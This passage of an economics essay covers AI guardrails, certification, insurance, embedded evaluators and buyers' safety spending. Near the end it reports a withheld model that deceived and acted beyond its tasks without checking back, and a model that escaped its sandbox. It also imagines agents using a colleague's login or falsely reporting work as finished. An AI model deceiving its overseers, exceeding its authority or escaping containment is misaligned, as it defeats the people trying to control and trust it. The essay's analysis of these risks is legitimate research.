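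A survey of workers suggests the same. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work in early 2024. People with stronger privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer kinds of task, mainly where the employer had no AI policy. The effects of restrictions and awareness measures did not differ noticeably. If having a policy weakens the link between worry and use regardless of what the policy contains, it may do so partly by reassuring people. But the sample may have been too small to reveal differences between policies, and employers with policies differ from others in many ways. The survey also excluded anyone whose worries had kept them from using ChatGPT at all.

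Workplace pilots rarely show whether guardrails change the decision to deploy, because they introduce several measures at once. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes a pilot in which the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees Microsoft's Copilot for eight weeks in 2025. Everyone got training, restricted data access and rules on human review together, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. Samsung's reversal is hard to interpret for the same reason, since contracts, training and management pressure all changed before it allowed outside chatbots.

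### A study that would settle it

Large randomised studies inside companies are feasible. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) describes one in which Microsoft worked with 66 large firms and randomly chose which participating workers got Copilot. A similar study could randomly choose which projects waiting for a security review get guardrails.

Each project would be randomly assigned no additional guardrail, a weak text filter or a strong one. Reviewers would be told truthfully that a project had a filter and what the filter was meant to do, but not how well it had performed in tests. If projects with either filter went live more often than projects without one, that would show that guardrails affect the decision to deploy. If the weak filter raised approvals as much as the strong one, the effect would not depend on how well a filter protects, and the weak filter would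 be raising approvals mostly by reassuring reviewers.

The researchers would have to record when each project launches and how many people can use it, as well as whether it launches. A guardrail might bring a launch forward by two months, or allow 500 users instead of 50, without changing whether the project eventually goes live. The researchers should also survey staff anonymously about unapproved use of language models, which a strict filter may increase.

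The researchers need to measure risk separately from the amount of use. They could plant the same number of fake customer records and harmless hidden instructions in every project, then count how many got through, which would measure the risk per message. Counting reported incidents would not work, because a project with a good filter would discover more leaks than a project without one. Similarly, Box points out that the safest airlines and hospitals often report the most incidents and near misses, because they look for them.

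A reviewer who sees a strong filter on one project may expect the same from an unprotected project reviewed later. Assigning whole review teams to an experimental group, instead of single projects, would avoid this, but it would require more projects because decisions by the same team resemble each other.

Suppose half of the projects go live without a filter, and the study should be able to detect a rise to 60%. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), each group needs about

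7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 projects,

or about 1,150 in all, before allowing for teams. Few companies have that many, so a cloud provider or a group of companies would have to run the study. To detect a rise from 50% to 70%, about 90 projects per group would be enough.

If leaving some projects without a filter is unacceptable, a company can introduce the filter in stages. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a firm that lowered its target for staff use of an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100 in some branches before others, and compared the changes between branches. A company could similarly introduce a guardrail one department at a time, ideally in random order. If managers chose the order, the departments keenest to deploy would probably go first, and their enthusiasm would look like an effect of the guardrail.

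Researchers without a company's cooperation might use the dates on which contracts come up for review. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) does this for GitHub Copilot, since firms reach their reviews at different times and some adopt Copilot then. Suppose a review raises guardrail use by 20 percentage points and deployment by 4. Among firms that adopted guardrails because of the review, guardrails would then raise deployment by 4 / 20 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. This assumes that the review affects deployment only through guardrails, which is doubtful because a firm that reviews a contract may also buy a better model or negotiate stronger data terms.

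Providers already have some of the outcome data. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) draws on OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise. These records show how much each organisation uses the service, but they exclude personal accounts, other providers and applications built on the API. A company that moved its staff from personal accounts to ChatGPT Enterprise after installing a guardrail would look like a new user in those records, even if its employees were doing the same work as before.

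## Whether buyers can tell real protection from a label

A security chief who buys a guardrail usually knows less about it than the vendor does. The vendor has seen the product fail, while the buyer sees a demonstration, a certificate and a list of customers. Economists have studied markets with this imbalance since 1970.

### Akerlof's lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars as its example. Owners know which cars are bad ("lemons" in American slang) and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and buyers offer even less.

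In Akerlof's model this can end all trade. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of p, owners offer only cars with a quality of p or less, which average p/2. To a buyer, the average car is worth

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p,

which is less than p whatever the price, so nobody buys. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

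In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson used the argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even where vendors compete. Anderson and Moore later added that developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code if most users cannot tell good security from bad.

Suppose sound protection costs 100 to supply and is worth 150 to the buyer, while a mere label costs almost nothing and is worth 20. If a share q of suppliers is sound, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay the average value, 150q + 20(1 − q). Sound suppliers cover their costs only if

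150q + 20(1 − q) ≥ 100, so q ≥ 80/130 ≈ 0.62.

If only half of the suppliers are sound, the price is 85. Sound suppliers lose 15 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market and the price falls to 20. The buyer ends up with a label and no real protection, even though both buyer and supplier would have been better off with a sale of sound protection at 120.

### What a buyer can find out alone

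Unlike a car owner, who learns within months whether the car is a lemon, a security buyer may never learn whether the protection is sound, because a year without a breach is likely either way. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a breach each year with sound protection and a 10% chance with only a label. If it starts out thinking the two equally likely, one year without a breach raises its confidence that the protection is sound from 50% to only 52%. Five such years raise it to 60%, still below the 62% at which suppliers of sound protection can survive.

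A buyer can learn much more from testing a filter than from waiting, at least about careless leaks. Suppose one filter catches 90% of pasted secrets and another catches 50%. A buyer could paste in 20 fake secrets and accept a filter that catches at least 15. The better filter would fail this test about 1% of the time, and the worse one would pass about 2%. The buyer has to write realistic secrets, but the test takes an afternoon. No such test exists for determined attackers, who adapt to the filter, so Akerlof's argument applies more strongly to protection against them.

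Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that Akerlof's model does not fit security, because his sellers know what they are selling and security vendors are as ignorant as their customers. It calls this a market for silver bullets. It cites as evidence a survey by the research firm Forrester, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey covered buyers, so it does not establish what vendors know.

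The objection still partly applies to guardrails, since a vendor that has tested its filter only on old attacks may sincerely overrate it. Honesty alone would not fix the market in that case, because the vendor would have nothing reliable to disclose until someone tested the filter on newer attacks.

Some buyers may not want to know whether a product really protects them. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because they are less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. A security chief with the same worry wants evidence of having been careful, and a label can provide it.

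### How strict a certificate must be

A certificate can keep sound suppliers in the market without being very accurate. Take the example in which half of the suppliers are sound, and suppose a certifier passes all of them but rejects 37.5% of the labels. Sound suppliers then make up

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625) ≈ 0.62, or 62%

of those with a certificate, just enough to support a price of 100. But 38% of the certified products are still mere labels. Buyers as a group therefore benefit from the certificate, although any one of them may be badly protected.

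If only a fifth of the suppliers are sound, the certifier has to reject 84% of the labels. Fees also increase the share it must reject. If a certificate costs each supplier 10, the price has to reach 110, and in the first case the certifier must reject 56% of the labels instead of 37.5%.

A guarantee, one of the remedies Akerlof lists, can distinguish suppliers of sound protection from suppliers of a mere label without a certifier, but only if it pays enough. Suppose sound protection costs 100 to supply and fails in 2% of cases, a label costs nothing and fails in 40%, and both sell for 150. If suppliers promise to refund the price after a failure, a supplier of labels expects to pay out 60 per sale and still earns 90. If they must pay 400 instead, it expects to lose 10 per sale, while a supplier of sound protection still earns 42. Contracts that limit a supplier's liability to its fees have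 the same weakness as the refund, because a supplier of labels can afford to sign them.

### Questionnaires, audits and certificates

Corporate buyers mostly rely on documents. The cheapest is the supplier questionnaire, which consists of the supplier's own claims and goes out of date when the supplier adds a language model to a product the buyer has already approved. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) quotes a security consultant, Colin Coghill, who asks how to manage risk when every vendor puts private data into models that can be tricked into leaking it.

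In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to include confidentiality and privacy. The criteria apply to any company that handles customers' data, so an auditor may check who can open the database without testing for prompt injection. The most useful pages for a buyer are the description of what the audit covered and the list of exceptions the auditor found.

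ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check, for example, whether the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and follows up on problems. A supplier whose model leaks data can still meet the standard if it has a proper process for dealing with leaks.

AIUC-1 certification gives the buyer of an agent more relevant information. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025. It combines an audit of the supplier's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent while the certificate is valid. But the tests don't cover the system a company creates when it connects the agent to the company's payment system.

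| Check | Who checks what | Who pays the checker | What a wrong verdict costs the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier describes itself and the buyer reads the answers | The buyer pays its own reviewers | The buyer suffers the leak, and may sue over a false answer |
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls | The supplier | Reputation, and in serious cases a lawsuit or a licence |
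| ISO 42001 | A certification body audits the supplier's management of AI | The supplier | Reputation, and possibly its accreditation |
| AIUC-1 | Auditors examine controls and testers attack the agent | The supplier | Reputation, plus claims if the certifier shares in the insurance risk |
| Insurance | The insurer assesses the applicant, often by questionnaire | The policyholder, through the premium | The insured loss, up to the policy limit |

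In three of the five rows, the supplier pays for its own evaluation. Anderson describes how this arrangement weakened government security ratings. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. A later European scheme made the vendor pay for the evaluation, and the international Common Criteria kept that rule. This gave vendors a reason to shop around for the evaluator that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Disputed cases are a poor sample of all evaluations, but Anderson also saw no working process for revoking licences, the penalty evaluators were supposed to fear.

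Who pays for a security failure, and how much, can matter more than how much anyone spends on security. In another of Anderson's examples, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks did.

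### Insurers

An insurer has a better incentive than a certifier to judge security accurately because it pays when it is wrong. If it charged less for agents that cannot send payments, buyers could see from the discount what that restriction is worth. Insurers need loss records to set such prices, and few exist for language models so far.

Many insurers have responded by narrowing their cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add optional clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The data firm Verisk wrote these clauses. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional services, which removes claims arising from almost any use of AI. An insurer may exclude AI because it doesn't know what to charge, so an exclusion doesn't mean that it has found a product unsafe.

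Other insurers have extended their cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a model performs worse than agreed, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops well below its starting level. The cyber insurer Coalition added wording in 2024 under which a security failure caused by AI counts as a security failure. Data leaks usually fall under cyber insurance, so a company worried about them should read that policy first and check whether it covers an agent that mails out a customer list by mistake. That may not count as a security failure, since no one has broken in.

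Insurers also have to worry about many customers losing money at once, a problem Anderson and Moore raise for attacks on computers in general. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all 1,000 use the same model and a single flaw exposes them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The expected loss is the same, but few insurers could survive a loss that large. An insurer may therefore refuse to cover a careful company because it uses the same model as the insurer's other customers.

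### Edelman's study of website seals

Certificates can attract the companies that buyers should avoid. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed privacy seals from TRUSTe or from BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American business association. TRUSTe charged the websites it certified up to about $8,000 a year, and BBBOnLine charged up to about $7,000.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular websites, using safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave each sign-up form a new e-mail address, and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs each site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

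| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

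Complex sites can fail automated tests in more ways and might also seek seals more often, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or e-mail forms. The negative link with TRUSTe's seal weakened but remained statistically significant. The better result for BBBOnLine is less certain. If its 287 sites failed at the general rate, about seven would be expected to fail, and three or fewer would fail by chance about 7% of the time.

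Edelman attributes the difference between the seals to how carefully each certifier checked applicants. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments and had revoked two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. Its stricter process was slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy seals. It later closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier may therefore be too small to help most buyers.

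TRUSTe's seal also became less reliable over time. Of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998, none were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. The untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the first members were reputable and gave the seal a good name, which later members could exploit. This comparison is rougher than the main one because it judges earlier members by how their sites behaved at the time of the study.

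TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of Edelman's paper that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. It also said that one of the four offending sites Edelman had named was on its customer list by mistake, and that two others had left the programme. The reply is strongest on what SiteAdvisor measured, since TRUSTe certified that sites disclosed and followed their privacy policies and did not limit how much e-mail they could send. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

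The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection regulator, later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013, which damaged the company's claim that its process was rigorous. TRUSTe settled the case and accepted an order not to misrepresent its certification process.

### Whether AI certificates resemble the seals

Certifiers of AI suppliers also earn fees from the companies they certify, and buyers may assume a certificate covers more than it does. ISO 42001 certification doesn't prove that a model won't leak confidential data, just as TRUSTe's seal didn't prove that a site sent no junk mail.

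Corporate buyers have some advantages over those shoppers. They can read an audit report instead of glancing at a badge, put its claims into a contract, and refuse to renew. SOC 2 auditors are supposed to examine evidence, whereas TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves.

If nearly all suppliers have a SOC 2 report because almost every large customer demands it, buyers can't infer much about a supplier from its having one. The newer AI certificates are voluntary, so the suppliers that seek them may be unusually careful, or they may be unknown firms trying to build a reputation. TRUSTe's history suggests that a clean record among the first few holders is weak evidence about later ones.

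No comparable study of AI certificates appears to exist, but Edelman's design would work for one. Researchers could open ordinary customer accounts with certified and uncertified suppliers of the same kind of agent, then run the planted-record test proposed earlier for guardrails on each supplier's agent.

### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason for this access: outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on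 the model itself.

Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, work at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

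The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, which a certificate normally doesn't show.

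In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

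OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four evaluators credible and their investigations valuable, but finds the programme falls short of the promise.

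Payment is a problem here too. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and other specialists published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet. They also want redactions to be temporary and limited to a few purposes, such as security and privacy, and funding to continue after an unflattering report. Some signatories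 work for evaluators and would benefit from these terms, but the terms would also make the reports more useful to readers.

### What a buyer learns from their reports

The insurer with the claims agent could learn from the evaluators. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception, the insurer would have a reason to test whether its own agent falsely reports work as finished. If an evaluator and a provider disagreed about a risk, the insurer could ask the provider about it before renewing the contract. But many of the reports have little to do with the insurer's problem. METR's November report, for example, is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which would do little to help the insurer predict whether an agent will mail a diagnosis to the wrong customer.

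Evaluators at the provider will not see how the insurer has set up its agent. The open letter exempts customers' sensitive data from the access it demands, with good reason. The evaluators cannot tell the insurer whether its salary files are open to all staff, whether someone has switched off half of its filters, or which tools its programmers connected last week. Apollo Research's point about procedures and controls applies to the insurer as much as to a laboratory.

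The insurer can hire its own testers to check the agent's security. It would then both pay for the test and bear the loss if the result were wrong, as the government did under the Orange Book. The result could still be unreliable if the claims department chose the testers, because that department wants the agent to pass. The security chief could choose them instead.

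## Which safety work buyers' worries pay for

A supplier can recover the cost of making a language model safer by charging more for it or winning customers from rivals, but only if buyers value the improvement enough to pay for it. The insurer with the claims agent will pay to avoid its own losses, but much of the harm its agent could do would fall on policyholders and strangers, who have no say in the purchase. How much safety work the insurer will pay for therefore depends on how much of the harm it bears.

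### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let E be the company's expected loss if it spends nothing more on security, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by its cost. Spending an amount z lowers the expected loss to R(z). The company should choose the z that minimises

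z + R(z).

Suppose R(z) = E / (1 + z/100,000), in dollars. The first $100,000 of spending then halves the expected loss, and the next $100,000 removes only another sixth of the original amount. At the best z, one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives

z = √(100,000 × E) − 100,000.

If E is $1 million, the best z is about $216,000, and an expected loss of $316,000 remains. The company could reduce it further, but each extra dollar spent would save less than a dollar. Even a company that bears all the harm therefore accepts almost a third of the original risk.

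Suppose the insurer bears only $400,000 of the $1 million loss and other people bear the rest. The best amount for it to spend, z, falls to $100,000, which leaves a total expected loss of $500,000. Spending another $116,000 would lower that total by $184,000 but save the insurer only $74,000. If the insurer bore less than $100,000 of the original loss, it would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

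A supplier faces a similar problem. Suppose a year of safety work costs $20 million, saves each of 500 customers $30,000, and prevents $45,000 of harm to other people for each customer. The customers will pay at most $15 million for the improvement, so the supplier loses money on work that prevents $37.5 million of harm. With 1,000 customers, it could charge up to $30 million and make a profit. A large supplier can therefore afford safety work that a small one cannot, provided its customers can tell that the work made a difference. Often they can't, for the reason Akerlof gave in his argument about lemons.

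### Assumptions and the 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions that describe how security spending lowers the chance of a breach. In both, the optimal spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss and is usually well below that. For the function in the example, the limit is 25%.

The percentage applies to the expected loss, not the cost of a breach. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost nearly $5 million in 2024. A company with a 10% chance of such a breach has an expected loss of about $500,000, so under the model it should spend at most about $184,000 on preventing the breach.

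The result depends on several simplifications. The company makes a single decision about a single threat, and it can lower the chance that an attack succeeds but not the chance that someone attacks. Protection improves smoothly with spending, but each extra dollar helps less than the last. The company is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million is as bad for it as a certain loss of $10,000. Gordon and Loeb consider risk neutrality unrealistic for catastrophic losses, so they exclude those losses.

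*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) accounts for a rational attacker who responds to defences, and finds that the Gordon-Loeb model often understates the spending needed. A defender may sensibly spend up to the full potential loss. Attacks also tend to come in bursts, and Callegaro and colleagues found that a company does better by raising its spending after an attack than by following a fixed plan.

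Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend money on security. Suppose an attack is certain and would cost $1 million if it succeeded. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to v^(1 + z/100,000), a function from their second family. If v is 50%, the best z is about $179,000. If v is 99%, the best z is zero, because each dollar lowers the chance of success too little. The same may be true of spending on text filters against determined attackers. An insurer that concludes this should spend elsewhere, for example on removing the agent's access to the payment system, which lowers the loss from a successful attack instead of the chance of one.

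### Who bears the harm

The $400,000 in the example is the insurer's own share. Suppose its customers bear another $350,000 and outsiders the remaining $250,000.

| Harm | Who bears it | What the buyer has reason to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's secrets leak | The buyer | Zero data retention, filters and narrow permissions |
| Customers' data leak | Customers, though the buyer may face fines, claims and lost business | The same controls, up to the buyer's share of the loss |
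| Someone uses a model for fraud or an attack | Outsiders | Very little, unless the culprit uses the buyer's account |
| A model acts against its instructions | The buyer, its customers or outsiders, depending on what the model does | Limits on what the model can do in the buyer's own systems |

The calculation assumes that the same spending reduces everybody's losses by the same proportion. This is roughly true when the insurer stops its agent from opening medical reports, which protects both the insurer and the patients. The assumption fails when outsiders need separate protection. If a provider has to build a special system to catch people who use its model to write malware, the insurer gains almost nothing from that system, so its best choice is to contribute nothing, however much harm the malware does.

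### Overlap and conflict with wider safety

Buyers and outsiders both benefit when an agent stays within its authorised tasks. An agent that opens an insurer's payroll system without permission could cost the insurer money, and the same habit in an agent connected to a power station could hurt thousands of people. A provider typically sells the same model to many customers, so training that weakens the habit for the insurer also weakens it for the power company. Honest reporting benefits both groups too. The insurer wants to know whether its agent checked a claim, and researchers who study dangerous behaviour need models that do not hide it.

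An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still hurt people. If an insurer tells its agent to reject valid claims, the agent harms policyholders by doing its authorised task. Buyers want the model to obey them, but outsiders sometimes need it to refuse. Safeguards against misuse also inconvenience buyers, because a model that refuses to help criminals find software flaws will sometimes refuse a company's own security engineers.

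Zero data retention puts buyers' interest in privacy in direct conflict with safety, because it hinders the search for attackers. Buyers also have little reason to pay for safety work during training. A model that escapes from a test environment may do great damage before any customer has used it.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, because of behaviour that buyers would also fear. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

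These failures seem closely related to what OpenAI was trying to improve. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An insurer could have the same difficulty, because an agent that keeps trying after a system refuses its request may find the missing form, or it may use a colleague's login.

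Customer demand plausibly explains part of this. Businesses that lost records to an overreaching agent might switch to a competitor, and OpenAI could foresee that. But Jain said the company wanted development to be safe within OpenAI as well as for users. On the same day, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Models learn from rewards during these runs, at a stage of training when customers don't see them.

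*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

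Pressure also came from staff, the public and politicians. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and a staff meeting where Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. According to Beaumont, AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI's announcement.

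The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it would have at another time. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so customers already had something new. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to pause new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses fewer sales by skipping a release. So the episode shows that OpenAI will withhold a model that fails its tests, but not how much revenue it would give up to do so.

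The recent incidents and the risk to OpenAI itself explain the decision better than customer demand does. If a model failed and OpenAI withheld it from customers but kept using it for its own work, concern about sales would be the likelier motive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers, which suggests that sales are only one of the company's concerns.

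### What buyers choose by

Purchasing surveys rank security near the top of buyers' criteria, but by a small margin. Futurum Group, a research firm, asked 876 decision-makers how they select AI vendors. Experience with AI was named by 52%, data handling and privacy controls by 51%, and price by 45%. The one-point difference between the first two is too small to be meaningful.

In an older survey quoted by Willison (2024), Menlo Ventures asked why organisations move to a new language model. Security and safety came first at 46%, ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which promotes its models as safe. The survey also combined security with safety, so a manager worried about leaks and one worried about dangerous models would have given the same answer.

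Price matters more when companies describe switches they have already made. Dataiku's *Best LLMs for business* cites a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers, 55% of whom had changed model provider at least once, mainly to cut costs. Dataiku sells software for managing several models at once, so it benefits if switching seems normal. Still, a past decision is better evidence than a list of what a manager considers important.

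Both results can be true if buyers treat security as a minimum requirement and then choose by price among the providers that meet it. Suppose the insurer considers five providers and rejects two that don't offer zero data retention. It then picks the cheapest of the other three and tells the pollster that it switched to save money.

Providers have a strong reason to meet a minimum requirement, but they gain nothing from the customers who set it by going further. A provider without zero retention, for example, loses every customer that requires it, but once it qualifies, those customers don't reward it for doing more. Similarly, if the insurer's checklist has a box for whether a provider tests for prompt injection, a provider whose model resists 99% of attacks gets the same tick as one whose model resists 60%.

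### Where security budgets go

ETR (2026), a technology research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders and found that 59% planned to spend more on protecting language models and other generative AI. This was the first year that category led the planned increases, ahead of cloud security. The figure includes any planned increase regardless of size, so an extra $5,000 counts as much as an extra $5 million.

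These plans had not yet led to many controls on agents. A fifth of the organisations had none, and only 3% had deployed controls widely in production. ETR's chief strategist, Erik Bradley, said that the control best able to prevent unauthorised actions was the least common. When asked about the hardest data protection problem, 36% named keeping sensitive data out of prompts, twice as many as named any other problem. Buyers thus focus on the kind of leak that mostly hurts them and their customers.

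BCG, a consulting firm, found a similar gap among about 300 security leaders. More than 80% were raising their budgets into 2027, but only 23% monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection. Companies with more of these controls were far less likely to report serious harm from leaks to AI tools or from unapproved use. BCG presents this as a correlation, and companies that buy such controls probably also patch their software faster and train their staff better. But monitoring also uncovers more incidents, so the true difference could be larger than reported.

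Some of the money for AI security comes from other security work. Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that nearly 90% of security chiefs in retail and hospitality expected to spend more on AI security, often by moving money within existing budgets. ETR found that the share of organisations planning to raise their security budgets by 10% or more fell from 40% in 2024 to 26% in 2026. A company that pays for a prompt filter by postponing software updates may end up less safe.

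Buyers pay for some tests as well as products. According to Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), large American companies spend about $300,000 a year on penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and 70% of security chiefs plan to spend more. Pentera sells this kind of testing. The $300,000 covers all of a company's systems, not just AI.

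Little of this spending pays directly for safer models, since most of it goes to companies that sell security software. BCG found that security chiefs like buying AI-based security tools from the leading AI laboratories, so part of the money reaches those laboratories. But an insurer that buys a network scanner from a laboratory is paying for a good scanner, and the laboratory can spend the profit on research on deception or on a faster model.

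### What companies would pay for safety

No published study appears to have measured how much companies would pay for different kinds of AI safety, but researchers have developed suitable methods in studies of individuals. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers chose one assistant at random, and participants who had bid at least what it cost to provide could buy it at that cost. Bids could not change the price, so participants had no reason to bid less than the assistant was worth to them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) instead had 829 people in four countries choose between pairs of AI systems with different traits.

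The second method would suit companies, because their security chiefs can hardly bid for contracts with their employers' money. Researchers could show each security chief pairs of offers that differ in price, data retention and how often the agent exceeds its task. If the chiefs were equally likely to choose a plan at $30 per user with ordinary retention and one at $34 with zero retention, zero retention would be worth $4 per user to them. If they would pay only 50 cents more for a provider that is better at catching criminals among its other customers, a provider that wanted to please them would have more reason to invest in zero retention.

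The prices customers pay give a rough idea of how much they value security. Those who pay OpenAI's 10% surcharge for regional storage, for example, must value it at least that much. But many may pay because a law requires regional storage, in which case the price reflects the cost of breaking the law rather than fear of a leak.

### Whether the money buys safety

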